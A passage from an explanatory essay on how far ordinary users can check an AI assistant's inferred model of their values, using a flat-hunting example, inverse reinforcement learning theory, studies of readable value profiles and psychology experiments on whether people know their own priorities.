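# Which parts of an AI's inferred model of a user's values can ordinary users check?

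## What an assistant's model of a user contains and what checking it means

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network that replies to text with text. Many people use the same assistant for months, and the companies that make these assistants have added ways to carry information from one conversation into the next. The assistant builds up a user model, which is everything it has inferred about the user and uses to shape its answers, whether as written text or as patterns of activity inside the network. A user model can include circumstances such as a job or home town, tastes, and broad claims about what matters to the person. Researchers who study the insides of language models use the term in much the same way. In one test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions liking the gym and heavy weights,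 and the network has to fill in the user's gender in a mock encyclopedia entry, which makes the gender it fills in part of its user model.

Some assistants show users part of this model as a readable memory summary and invite corrections. A user presumably knows better than any company whether she likes quiet streets, and she could read the summary and correct a mistake in a minute. How well this works depends a lot on the kind of claim she has to judge.

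### How an assistant comes to hold a user model

Saved notes are the simplest source. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. ChatGPT can also save notes without being told to. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 memory entries from real users' ChatGPT histories and searched the messages that triggered them for phrases like "remember" or "note that". Only 4% of the entries followed such a request.

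Summaries of past chats go further, because a background process reads many old conversations, writes a synthesis and revises it over time. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a statement about a past trip. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025 and a much extended one in 2026. Anthropic has moved in roughly the opposite direction. Claude's older memory feature rewrote a summary every 24 hours, while the current one saves separate topics as the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

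Retrieval leaves a user's old material where it is and searches it when a question comes in. The system then gives the language model the question and any passages that look relevant. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Google's version can draw on a user's email and photographs, which often exceed what the model can take in at once by orders of magnitude, so software has to select from them. If an assistant infers from old restaurant bookings that a user dislikes crowded rooms, it may make that inference anew each time she asks about dinner, so there may be no stored statement for her to check or correct beforehand.

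The part of a user model inside the network is the hardest to see. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as education and gender. They then compressed each network's internal activity into 128 numbers from which they could recover most of its answers. When they altered those numbers and fed them back into one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of its answers about the user flipped, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. In their illustration, changing the inferred income from middle to low shifts travel suggestions towards cheaper options, even though income isn't written down anywhere. The much larger networks behind commercial assistants probably have such internal states too, but the percentages may not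 carry over.

Developers can also train a network further on one person's data or against a reward model fitted to that person. *Tailored to you* (2026) contrasts these two methods with placing summaries in the prompt. Either method would put what the system has learned about her into the network's numerical settings, where she would have no text to read. She may not see all of the written part either. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the memory summary can omit details.

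All these routes involve a difference between what a user said and what a system concluded. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two hops: the first extracts facts that the user stated, and the second derives conclusions from those facts using general knowledge about people. In its example, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave from her manager. She hasn't described her role at work, her relationship with the manager or her health, but a language model can plausibly infer something about all three. An extracted fact can be wrong because the system misread her or her life has changed, while a conclusion can be wrong even if the system read every word correctly.

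### Five kinds of entry

Suppose a user is looking for a flat to rent and has talked it over with an assistant for some weeks. Her user model might by now hold these five entries:

- "Works in Leeds" is a fact entry, a claim about her circumstances.
- "Likes top floors" is a preference entry, a claim that she likes one specific kind of thing more than another.
- "Quiet counts twice as much as a short commute" states a priority, meaning how much of one good she would give up for another.
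- "Values independence" is a value entry, a claim about a broad aim that guides her across situations.
- "Accepts noise if the let is temporary" is a scope condition. It states when a preference, priority or value applies and when it does not.

Entries of the same kind can have different origins. A user may have typed that she works in Leeds, or the assistant may have guessed it from her questions about morning trains.

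A preference entry implies a comparison, even when it looks as simple as a fact entry. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) separates desire, which concerns a single object, from preference, which compares alternatives, and notes that people judge the same object differently when they rate it alone than when they compare it with another. The entry "Likes top floors" doesn't specify the alternative. The user might always choose a top floor over a basement but still prefer a ground floor with a garden.

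In a formula, a priority is a weight. Let the assistant score each flat from 0 to 10 for quiet and for shortness of commute, and add them up with quiet multiplied by a weight w:

score = w × quiet + commute

Flat A is quiet and far out (quiet 8, commute 3). Flat B is noisier and close to work (quiet 5, commute 8). With the entry's weight of w = 2, A wins by 19 to 18. With w = 1, B wins by 13 to 11. The two flats tie at w = 5/3, or about 1.67. The entry therefore picks the wrong flat if her real weight is 1.5, but the right one if her real weight is 3, even though 3 is further from 2. "Twice as much" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scales. Twice per decibel and twice per point on a ten-point scale are different claims, and a user who reads the English sentence can't tell which one the system is using.

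Value entries are even less tied to any particular flat. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance", that guide a person's life, and distinguishes a value from a preference, which is what someone selects over something else. Both parts of Schwartz's phrase make a value entry hard to review. Because a value applies across situations, the entry "values independence" does not settle whether the user should live alone, avoid a landlord who lives downstairs or stay within walking distance of a station. Values also vary in importance, and the entry omits how she ranks independence against security or closeness to family, which would matter most, so she can sincerely agree with it and still tell the assistant very little.

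Scope conditions, the limits on where a preference applies, are easy to overlook because a profile without them still reads well. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) includes invented examples of machine-written profiles and of the same profiles after users edit them. The edited versions contain many scope conditions, such as no violent films "unless they have great cinematography", and outdoor markets on sunny days but not far away. The machine-written drafts contain none. Venkatachary lists the resulting fault among the known problems of Google's system. A user who likes coffee shops and asks for a trip to Australia may get an itinerary of coffee shops. A person checking that profile would find no error, because the user does like coffee shops. In the flat search, the assistant would keep recommending flat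 A for a three-month let if the condition were lost, when the weight on quiet should have dropped, perhaps to nothing.

### Three standards for a right entry

Whether a fact entry is right depends on something outside the model, such as whether she works at a desk in Leeds for her employer. The other four kinds of entry have no such outside record, and there are at least three competing standards for judging whether they are right.

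The obvious standard is the user's own report. By this standard, an entry in the model is right if she would describe herself that way. Economists call what she reports a stated preference. Reports are easy to collect, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out that people may answer dishonestly and that a question's wording can shift the answer.

Another standard is revealed preference, on which an entry is right if it fits the user's past choices. But those choices need interpretation. In Venkatachary's example, the system infers from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user enjoys heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. Choices made by mistake, out of habit or for lack of alternatives also leave the same sort of record as choices made from real liking.

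On the remaining standard, an entry is right if she would endorse it after reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to a whole course of events by considering how far a person still supports it when judging by the preferences they hold at the end. The answer depends on when one asks. This standard also takes the most work to apply, since someone has to decide how to elicit the later judgement and which parts of the past count as open to revision. Researchers often use a substitute. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) treat stated preferences as proxies for what people would choose after careful thought. This is convenient, but it merges two of the three standards.

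Checking a user model against what people say they value can give a different result from checking it against what they choose. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to compare pairs of imagined emails and choose the one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort of writing them, the importance of the sender and type. When participants ranked these four factors afterwards, urgency came first. Across their 750 choices, however, effort correlated at about 0.6 with wanting help, and urgency at about zero. A rule that weighted the factors by people's reports predicted 57.7% of the choices, while one with weights taken from their behaviour predicted 61.3%. The paper calls this a complete inversion, which is too strong, since effort came a close second in the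 reported ranking (an average rank of 2.18, against 2.06 for urgency) and the emails were invented. Still, a user model that recorded "urgency matters most" would have matched the participants' reports but not their choices.

Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour, which may be sound advice for email drafts but applies poorly to other settings. The young adults whom Kim and colleagues interviewed engaged with low-quality news that they did not endorse, so they would have wanted a system to discount that behaviour. (The study cannot show how common this gap is, because it had only 20 participants and the researchers had screened out people without one.) *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that relying on self-report does not solve the problem either, because people often know the result of an intuitive decision but know little about how they reached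 it.

The three standards can give three different results for the same entry. The flat-hunter reports that quiet counts twice as much as a short commute. The flats she has saved are mostly on loud streets near her office, which suggests she gives quiet less weight than a short commute. A year later, after many nights above a bar, she thinks quiet should have counted three times as much. The entry "twice as much" is right by her report, too high by her choices and too low by her considered view. When she reads it on a screen and presses "approve", she is checking it against her report. Her approval is evidence about her choices or her considered view only if her self-description happens to match them.

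Two other measurements can be mistaken for correctness. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memory entries in their data were directly grounded in what the user had written, which shows that those entries agree with the conversation. The conclusion about heavy metal was also grounded, in a real receipt. Holmov and colleagues measure how well one can read the network's estimate of a user, and they stress that the estimate may differ from the user's true attributes.

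### Checking as three abilities

A person who checks a user model has to notice the wrong entries, leave the correct ones alone and make corrections that change what the assistant does. The first two have standard measures. The catch rate is the share of wrong entries that a reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct entries that a reviewer rejects. Neither means much without the other, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

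Whether a user's correction has any effect depends at least as much on the system as on the user. Radlinski and colleagues call a profile scrutable if it is short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly, and they add that edits must bring visible improvements quickly or people will not bother. A readable profile can still fail the second requirement. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) tested a recommender that predicts film ratings from a written profile. They replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery thrillers and had the system score 330 titles, a third of them crime. Predicted ratings rose slightly, by about the same amount for romance, action and crime, and the share of crime titles in the top fifty went from 28% to 30%. A user who made this edit would have seen it accepted but kept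 getting much the same list. The researchers attribute this to the training objective, not the text profile. The system had learned to predict ratings for items that people had already picked for themselves, and it used the profile mostly to estimate how generously someone rates.

A correction can also change more than the user intended. When Holmov and colleagues rewrote one attribute inside Llama-3.1-8B, answers about the other twelve flipped 37% of the time on average. A correction can also stop working over time. Venkatachary describes a user who tells the assistant that she does not usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The flat-hunter can test her correction by changing "twice as much" to "as much", which should move flat B above flat A. Even a correction that works may give the system little information unless it rules out some of the competing user models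 that still fit the evidence.

### What an approval is worth

Reviewers can fail at the first of these abilities without anyone noticing, because an approval looks the same whether or not they thought about it. Reviewers who rubber-stamp approve nearly everything they are shown, right or wrong, so their approval carries little information. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than one's own knowledge warrants. Yun and colleagues warn of it when people rely too heavily on an AI's explanation of their own values. Haste, boredom and having nothing at stake would also lead to rubber-stamping.

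A user's approval can add little evidence that an entry is right. Suppose that 80 of 100 entries are right and 20 are wrong, and that users approve 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. Their false alarm rate is 5% and their catch rate is 15%. They approve 76 right entries and 17 wrong ones, so the chance that an approved entry is right is 76/93, or about 82%, compared with 80% before anyone checked.

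In general, if a is the share of entries that are right, f the false alarm rate and c the catch rate, the chance that an approved entry is right is

a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − c)]

When c equals f, this comes to a, and approval carries no information. With a at 80% and f at 5%, everything turns on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Entries approved, of 100 | Share of approved entries that are right |
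|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 80% |
| 15% | 93 | 82% |
| 50% | 86 | 88% |
| 80% | 80 | 95% |

The worst reviewers in the table approve 95% of entries and the best approve 80%. A company that reported the approval rate as a measure of accuracy would therefore report higher accuracy when its reviewers were worse.

Rejections carry more information. In the worked example, users reject seven entries, three of which are wrong, so a rejection raises the chance that an entry is wrong from 20% to 43%. That is a good reason to ask a follow-up question, but not to delete rejected entries automatically, which would remove four correct entries along with the three wrong ones.

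An average catch rate can also hide large differences between kinds of entry. Suppose 40 of the 100 entries are facts, four of them wrong, and the other 60 concern preferences, priorities, values and scope, 16 of them wrong. Suppose too that users catch three of the four wrong facts and none of the other errors, and wrongly reject 5% of the correct entries of each kind. The overall catch rate is still 15%. But approval raises confidence in a fact entry from 90% to 97%, while confidence in the other entries falls from 73% to 72%. For those entries, approval is very slightly worse than no review because users removed only correct ones.

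## What theory says can be checked by inspection or by test cases

An outside record can confirm that the flat-hunter "works in Leeds", but no such record exists for the entries about what she wants. Some of the difficulty in checking those entries would remain even if she knew herself perfectly. A system that infers her wants from her actions will usually find several accounts that fit those actions equally well, and these accounts may later recommend different flats. Mathematical work on this problem helps separate what she could check by reading an entry from what she could check only by judging examples.

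### Why behaviour fits many accounts

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's goal from its actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The machine looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the policy is given and the reward function has to be inferred. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy. The set always includes the function that gives every outcome zero, because under that function all behaviour scores the same. Ng and Russell narrowed the set with a rule of thumb, preferring reward functions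 under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. The reward function chosen this way therefore depends partly on the rule as well as on the observations.

In the flat search, the reward function is the earlier score, now with a weight on each feature:

score = (weight on quiet × quiet) + (weight on commute × commute)

If the weights are written as a pair, with quiet first, then (2, 1) and (4, 2) always give the same flat the highest score, because the second pair doubles every score. Choices between flats can't distinguish the two pairs, so only the ratio of the weights can be checked. The user loses nothing, because both pairs lead to the same recommendations.

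Weights (2, 1) and (1, 1) rank only some pairs of flats differently. Suppose flat C scores 3 for quiet and 1 for commute, flat D scores 1 and 2, and flat E scores 1 and 4. The table also includes the earlier pair, A and B.

| Choice, with (quiet, commute) | Weights (2, 1) | Weights (1, 1) | Ratio at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (3, 1) or D (1, 2) | C, 7 to 4 | C, 4 to 3 | 0.5 |
| C (3, 1) or E (1, 4) | C, 7 to 6 | E, 5 to 4 | 1.5 |
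| A (8, 3) or B (5, 8) | A, 19 to 18 | B, 13 to 11 | 1.67 |

If the weight on commute is 1 and the weight on quiet is r, flat C scores 3r + 1 and flat E scores r + 4. The choice flips where the scores tie, which is when 3r + 1 = r + 4, or r = 1.5. The user should pick C if r is above 1.5 and E if it is below.

If she picks C over D, the system learns only that her ratio is above 0.5, which it probably assumed anyway. Picking C over E is an informative correction because it rules out (1, 1), a user model that had fitted the evidence until then. If she also picks B over A, her ratio must lie between 1.5 and 1.67, so the entry "quiet counts twice as much" contradicts her choices. She can give both answers without thinking about a ratio.

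Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, made this kind of reasoning general. They group together all the reward functions that a source of data could never separate, however much of it one collected, and then ask whether the members of each group lead to the same result in the intended use. If they do, the ambiguity is harmless. While C and D are the only flats on offer, it doesn't matter whether her weights are (2, 1) or (1, 1). It starts to matter when E comes on the market. Skalse and colleagues also prove a much stronger result about changed circumstances. For a broad class of data, a reward function can fit everything seen in one environment and still assign almost arbitrary values in another where the same actions have different consequences. (The result depends on letting rewards vary with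 what an action leads to.)

Their analysis also shows that a person's mistakes can be informative. Perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order of the options, but under the usual model of error, called Boltzmann noise, the chance of picking the better option grows with the gap in score, from 73% for a gap of 1 to 88% for a gap of 2. Flat C beats E by 1 under weights (2, 1) and by 2 under (4, 2), so a large number of repeated choices could in principle distinguish these weights, which perfectly consistent choices never could. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. The advantage also disappears if the system has to estimate the size of her errors. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves, for a related model, that scaling rewards and errors up together leaves every choice probability unchanged. It also proves that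 comparisons never fix the absolute level of a reward, so her preference for A over B doesn't show whether she would want to live in either.

### Preferences, mistakes and beliefs

So far, the flat-hunter has chosen whatever scores highest by her own weights, apart from random error. People also make systematic mistakes, which create a worse ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

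Suppose most of the flats a user has saved are on loud streets near her office. She may care more about her commute than about quiet, and choose well. She may care more about quiet but misjudge the noise because she views flats on weekday mornings. Or she may want the worst flat available but consistently choose against her own preferences. Each explanation can perfectly predict both the flats she has saved and the next one she saves.

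Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't rule out the perverse account. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. This requires a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has precisely defined. By this measure, the perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one, since it differs only by a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. Some accounts with no real goals, such as one on which she wants to do whatever she does, are simpler than any that a human would find reasonable. They conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are premises about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone.

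This is a worst-case result, and in practice systems can take such assumptions from people. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Everyone assumes that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not. They find that language models also give sensible reasons when asked to explain choices in words. That would probably rule out the perverse flat-hunter, but not the woman who likes a short commute or the woman who misjudges noise. Both are believable, and they need opposite corrections.

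Attention and habit also make it harder to infer her values from her choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as attention multiplied by the difference in worth, plus a default pull towards one option. Suppose she pays full attention and picks the flat near the office 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1. The near flat may be worth one point more to her, with no default pull (1 × 1 + 0 = 1). Or the quiet flat may be worth one point more, but the website lists near flats at the top, which adds a pull of 2 towards them (1 × −1 + 2 = 1). Her beliefs can also affect her choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour doesn't determine a unique combination of rewards, beliefs and patience without further restrictions. For example, she may be avoiding a quiet district only because she thinks no bus goes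 there.

A longer history doesn't necessarily help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce identical archives but have different best actions. Any procedure that uses only the archive makes the same guesses in both worlds, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. A reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a justified assumption that rules out one of the worlds can tell them apart.

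This is a good theoretical argument for letting users check their profiles, because an answer from the user can supply information that no amount of history contains. But pressing "approve" is also an action, and a system that learns from it has to assume something about why people press it. That assumption would be false if they were rubber-stamping. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They studied standard models of choice, not approval buttons, but similar errors may arise with buttons because learning from them also requires a model of the user.

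### Certifying weights with a few choices

Suppose the user can tell which of two flats she prefers. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask how few questions she would then need to establish that a machine shares her values. They compare this to a driver's test, with the user as examiner. The machine passes if everything it might do under its own reward function would also be optimal under hers.

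The test starts with a list of comparisons in which the user's weights make one option strictly better. Each comparison gives an inequality that the AI's weights must satisfy. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so only the rest become questions.

In the flats example, suppose her weights are (2, 1) and C, D and E are the whole market, so she wants C. An assistant will recommend C if its ratio is above 0.5, which puts C ahead of D, and above 1.5, which puts C ahead of E. Any ratio above 1.5 is also above 0.5, so the comparison with D is redundant (provided the assistant gives commute a positive weight). She therefore only needs to ask whether it would choose C or E. If it chooses C, she has certified it for this market without reading a number. She hasn't certified the entry "twice as much", though, because an assistant with a ratio of 1.6 also passes, and once A and B come up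 for rent it will recommend B when she wants A.

In the paper's small example, a robot crosses a grid in which reaching the goal square earns 50 points, each white square subtracts 1 and each water square subtracts 50. Two questions are enough to certify any robot that scores routes by these features: whether it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more white squares, and whether it prefers crossing white squares to crossing water. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues collected up to 100 preferences from a simulated person and removed the redundant ones. One of the tests that classified every candidate correctly needed only six questions.

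In this theory, reading the weights directly takes the fewest queries of any check, just one. But the examiner has to know her own weights as numbers, on the same scales the machine uses, and only experiments on self-knowledge can show whether people do. Preference questions are easier for her, since she only has to recognise the better of two flats.

The guarantee assumes that the machine scores options by adding up weighted features it shares with the person, and that it acts consistently on those scores. Without consistency, no finite number of observed actions can certify the machine exactly, because one that acts at random might pass by luck. Chat assistants may well not be consistent in this way. The film recommender described earlier barely changed its list after a complete rewrite of the user's profile, so certifying the profile would have revealed little about the films it suggested.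 The person has to be consistent as well, or the test will encode preferences that she doesn't hold.

### When the model lacks something she cares about

A test can also mislead when the system's model lacks a feature. Suppose the flat-hunter's real score is quiet + commute + daylight, but the system has no entry for daylight. In flats B, C, D and E, daylight happens to equal quiet, so she chooses among them exactly as if quiet had a weight of 2. Daylight and quiet differ in flat A, a quiet basement with a daylight score of 1.

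She gives A 12 points and B 18, so she picks B. The system, with its weight of 2 on quiet, predicted A. It can account for her choice by lowering the ratio below 1.67, while her earlier choice of C over E keeps the ratio above 1.5. A value of 1.6 fits everything she has done. The system now has a precise estimate based on two informative answers, and no evidence of an error. If she is then offered an even quieter basement (quiet 9, commute 3, daylight 1), the system will score it above B, 17.4 to 16, but she prefers B, 18 to 13.

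Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without assessing whether any of them is. The paper's robot arm estimates how well its hypotheses explain a person's demonstrations and corrections, and uses that estimate to decide how to learn from them. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when its confidence drops below a threshold. Brown and colleagues cite this line of work as a reason to think that people and machines could come to share features. This approach would not have helped with the basement, at least at first, because a ratio of 1.6 explains her choices perfectly.

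Reading the profile can reveal omissions that test cases miss. A user who sees "quiet counts 1.6 times as much as a short commute" can't verify the number, but she might notice that the profile never mentions daylight. The profile might also lack a scope condition, such as "accepts noise if the let is temporary", which weights on quiet and commute can't express. A test made up of long lets won't expose that gap, but she might notice it while reading if she happens to think of temporary lets.

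Listing every feature isn't practical, since two options can differ in thousands of ways. Wojtowicz and colleagues used a language model to find ten or fifteen readable features for each of four kinds of choice. The features captured roughly 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for chatbot replies. These percentages measure variation in a neural network's encoding of the options, not in people's choices, so much of the remainder may be detail that nobody cares about. But with so much left out, the features could easily miss something people do care about, such as daylight.

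### How much a readable profile keeps

Most memory summaries contain sentences but no weights. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information is lost when a system describes a person in words. One language model, the encoder, read some of a person's ratings, such as answers to an opinion survey, and wrote a list of values the person might hold. Another, the decoder, used the list to predict that person's other ratings. The researchers trained only the decoder.

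They scored predictions by log loss, which is low when the decoder gives a high probability to the answer that the person really chose. The information in a profile is the amount by which it lowers the loss, compared with knowing nothing about the person. On OpinionQA, a survey of American opinions, the loss was 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with a profile and 0.829 with up to 32 of the person's actual ratings. The share of information that the profile kept is therefore

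(0.987 − 0.870) / (0.987 − 0.829) = 0.117 / 0.158, or 74%.

The result depended a great deal on which model wrote the profile:

| Ratings | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2, 27B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions (OpinionQA) | 74% | 76% | 43% |
| Hate speech | 76% | 33% | 18% |
| Toxic conversations (DICES) | 71% | −36% | −14% |
| Moral judgements (ValuePrism) | 94% | 78% | 72% |

A negative figure means that the decoder predicted worse with the profile than with nothing. All three encoders date from 2024, and current models may lose less. The 94% is a special case because each "rater" in ValuePrism is a single written value, right or duty rather than a person, and a short text should be able to capture what was already a short text. For real people, the best encoder kept between 71% and 76%.

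These are shares of the information the decoder could get from the ratings, which is much less than everything about the person. On OpinionQA, even the raw ratings removed only 16% of the loss. Accuracy rose from 52% with no information to 60% with a profile and 62% with the ratings.

If the assistant answers from the profile text alone, the missing quarter makes it less accurate, but the user can read everything it has about her. If it also searches her old conversations, the missing quarter can still affect its answers, and she could approve every line of the profile without seeing that part.

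The part that survives may also be wrong about her reasons. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could support the same ratings and that the encoder may choose among them arbitrarily. They told the encoder it could speculate as long as its list was exhaustive. On the toxicity data, assigning each person one of eight stock profiles kept 93% of the information, while individually written profiles kept 71%. Evidently, a description can predict someone's ratings well even if it wasn't written about her. The study did test whether profiles changed predictions in ways that made sense. Gemini matched profiles to predictions correctly 80–96% of the time, on pairs chosen because their predictions differed most. The study did not have human raters judge their own profiles.

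### Close calls

We can work out from the theory which answers would be informative, but not whether real people give them reliably. They may not, because the most useful questions tend to be hard. To separate two nearby ratios, a test needs a pair of flats whose flip point lies between them, and a user near the flip point finds the two flats almost equally good. With the Boltzmann errors used above, a user with weights (2, 1) would pick C over D 95% of the time, but that answer gives the system almost no information. She would answer the more useful question, C or E, correctly only 73% of the time. Repeating it with different flats would average out random errors, but not a consistent bias, such as one towards whichever flat appears first.

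Brown and colleagues ran a small pilot with real people's preferences in the driving simulator. The resulting test was 72% accurate, while the best tests built from simulated preferences reached 100%. A single pilot can't show how much of that gap came from inconsistent answers and how much came from people noticing things on the road that the model had no feature for.

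## Experiments on whether people know their own priorities

Reading the weights is in theory the quickest check, but it only works if the user knows her own weights. Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether people do. Early studies suggested that people know little about how they choose, but more recent studies with better measurements have found that they know a fair amount, at least when the options have few features.

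### The sceptical case

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They held that people explain a choice by applying a general theory about what would plausibly cause it, so the explanation is right only when the theory happens to be right. In their best-known demonstration, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

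Another of their experiments tests the theory more directly. Students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, either with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description believed it had added to the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted much the same effect, so those who had could have reached their answers without consulting their own reactions.

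The stockings experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people tend to examine such items from left to right. A shopper who keeps the newer pair unless it seems worse than the last one will end up choosing the pair on the right, and she can truthfully say that she was judging quality. According to a commentary published with their review, identical stockings also give people no good reason for their choice, so any reason they offer is bound to be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken. By contrast, a woman who turns down a flat above a bar probably has a reason.

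### Comparing two lists of weights

Other researchers tried to measure self-knowledge numerically. They asked a person to judge a series of cases, such as patients with various symptoms and test results. They then used regression, a statistical method, to find the weights on the features that best reproduced her judgements. The person also reported her own weights, for example by dividing 100 points among the features. The correlation between the two lists of weights is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

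Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, reviewed experiments comparing people's stated priorities with those inferred from their judgments, and found "serious discrepancies" between the two. People tended to overstate the importance of minor features and understate their reliance on major ones. In a 1972 study by Slovic and others, the correlation between stated and inferred priorities was only 0.34 for 13 stockbrokers picking stocks.

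A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that people lack self-knowledge. In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) describes the two lists as separate attempts to recover the same model, either of which can fail. The regression assumes that people weigh every feature and add up the results. But when Rakow and his colleagues asked mental health practitioners how they made decisions, many picked descriptions closer to a troubleshooting guide than to a balance sheet. Someone who decides that way can't accurately describe how she does it by assigning points to features.

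The made-up cases used in these experiments can also mislead. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs because real patients often have both. When the two vary separately in made-up cases, he may rely sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. A regression on his judgments then gives each sign a moderate weight, while he reasonably reports that both are very important.

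Timing also matters. Participants usually rated the features once, after making dozens or hundreds of judgements. Lagnado and colleagues (2006), in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, instead asked people for their reasons after every prediction, and these agreed well with the weights inferred from their predictions. Interviews may also work better than asking people to assign points to features. In a study of 19 flight instructors that Newell and Shanks describe, the policies that 12 of them explained in structured interviews predicted their judgements better than the regression weights did.

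### A hundred choices between homes or films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) dealt with several of these problems in five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options, with a table showing how the options compared on nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Participants were asked to notice how they were choosing but weren't told that they would have to report it.

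Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

- deciding on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
- noting which option was better on an attribute but ignoring by how much

The researchers fitted models with and without these shortcuts to each person's choices. Only 40% of participants used the full weigh-and-add method that earlier studies had assumed for everyone.

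| Measure | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for the three heaviest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

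These correlations surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average guess of 0.32.

Around half of the participants in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, used a single attribute. The fitted weights for such a person are a one and eight zeros, so she gets a correlation of 1 just by naming the right attribute. This shows that she knows what she looked at, but not whether she knows how she trades one good against another, because she made no trades. Leaving these people out lowers the average correlations only slightly. It has a larger effect on the standardised slope relating reported weights to fitted ones across participants, which fell from 0.65 to 0.44 in the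 first home study.

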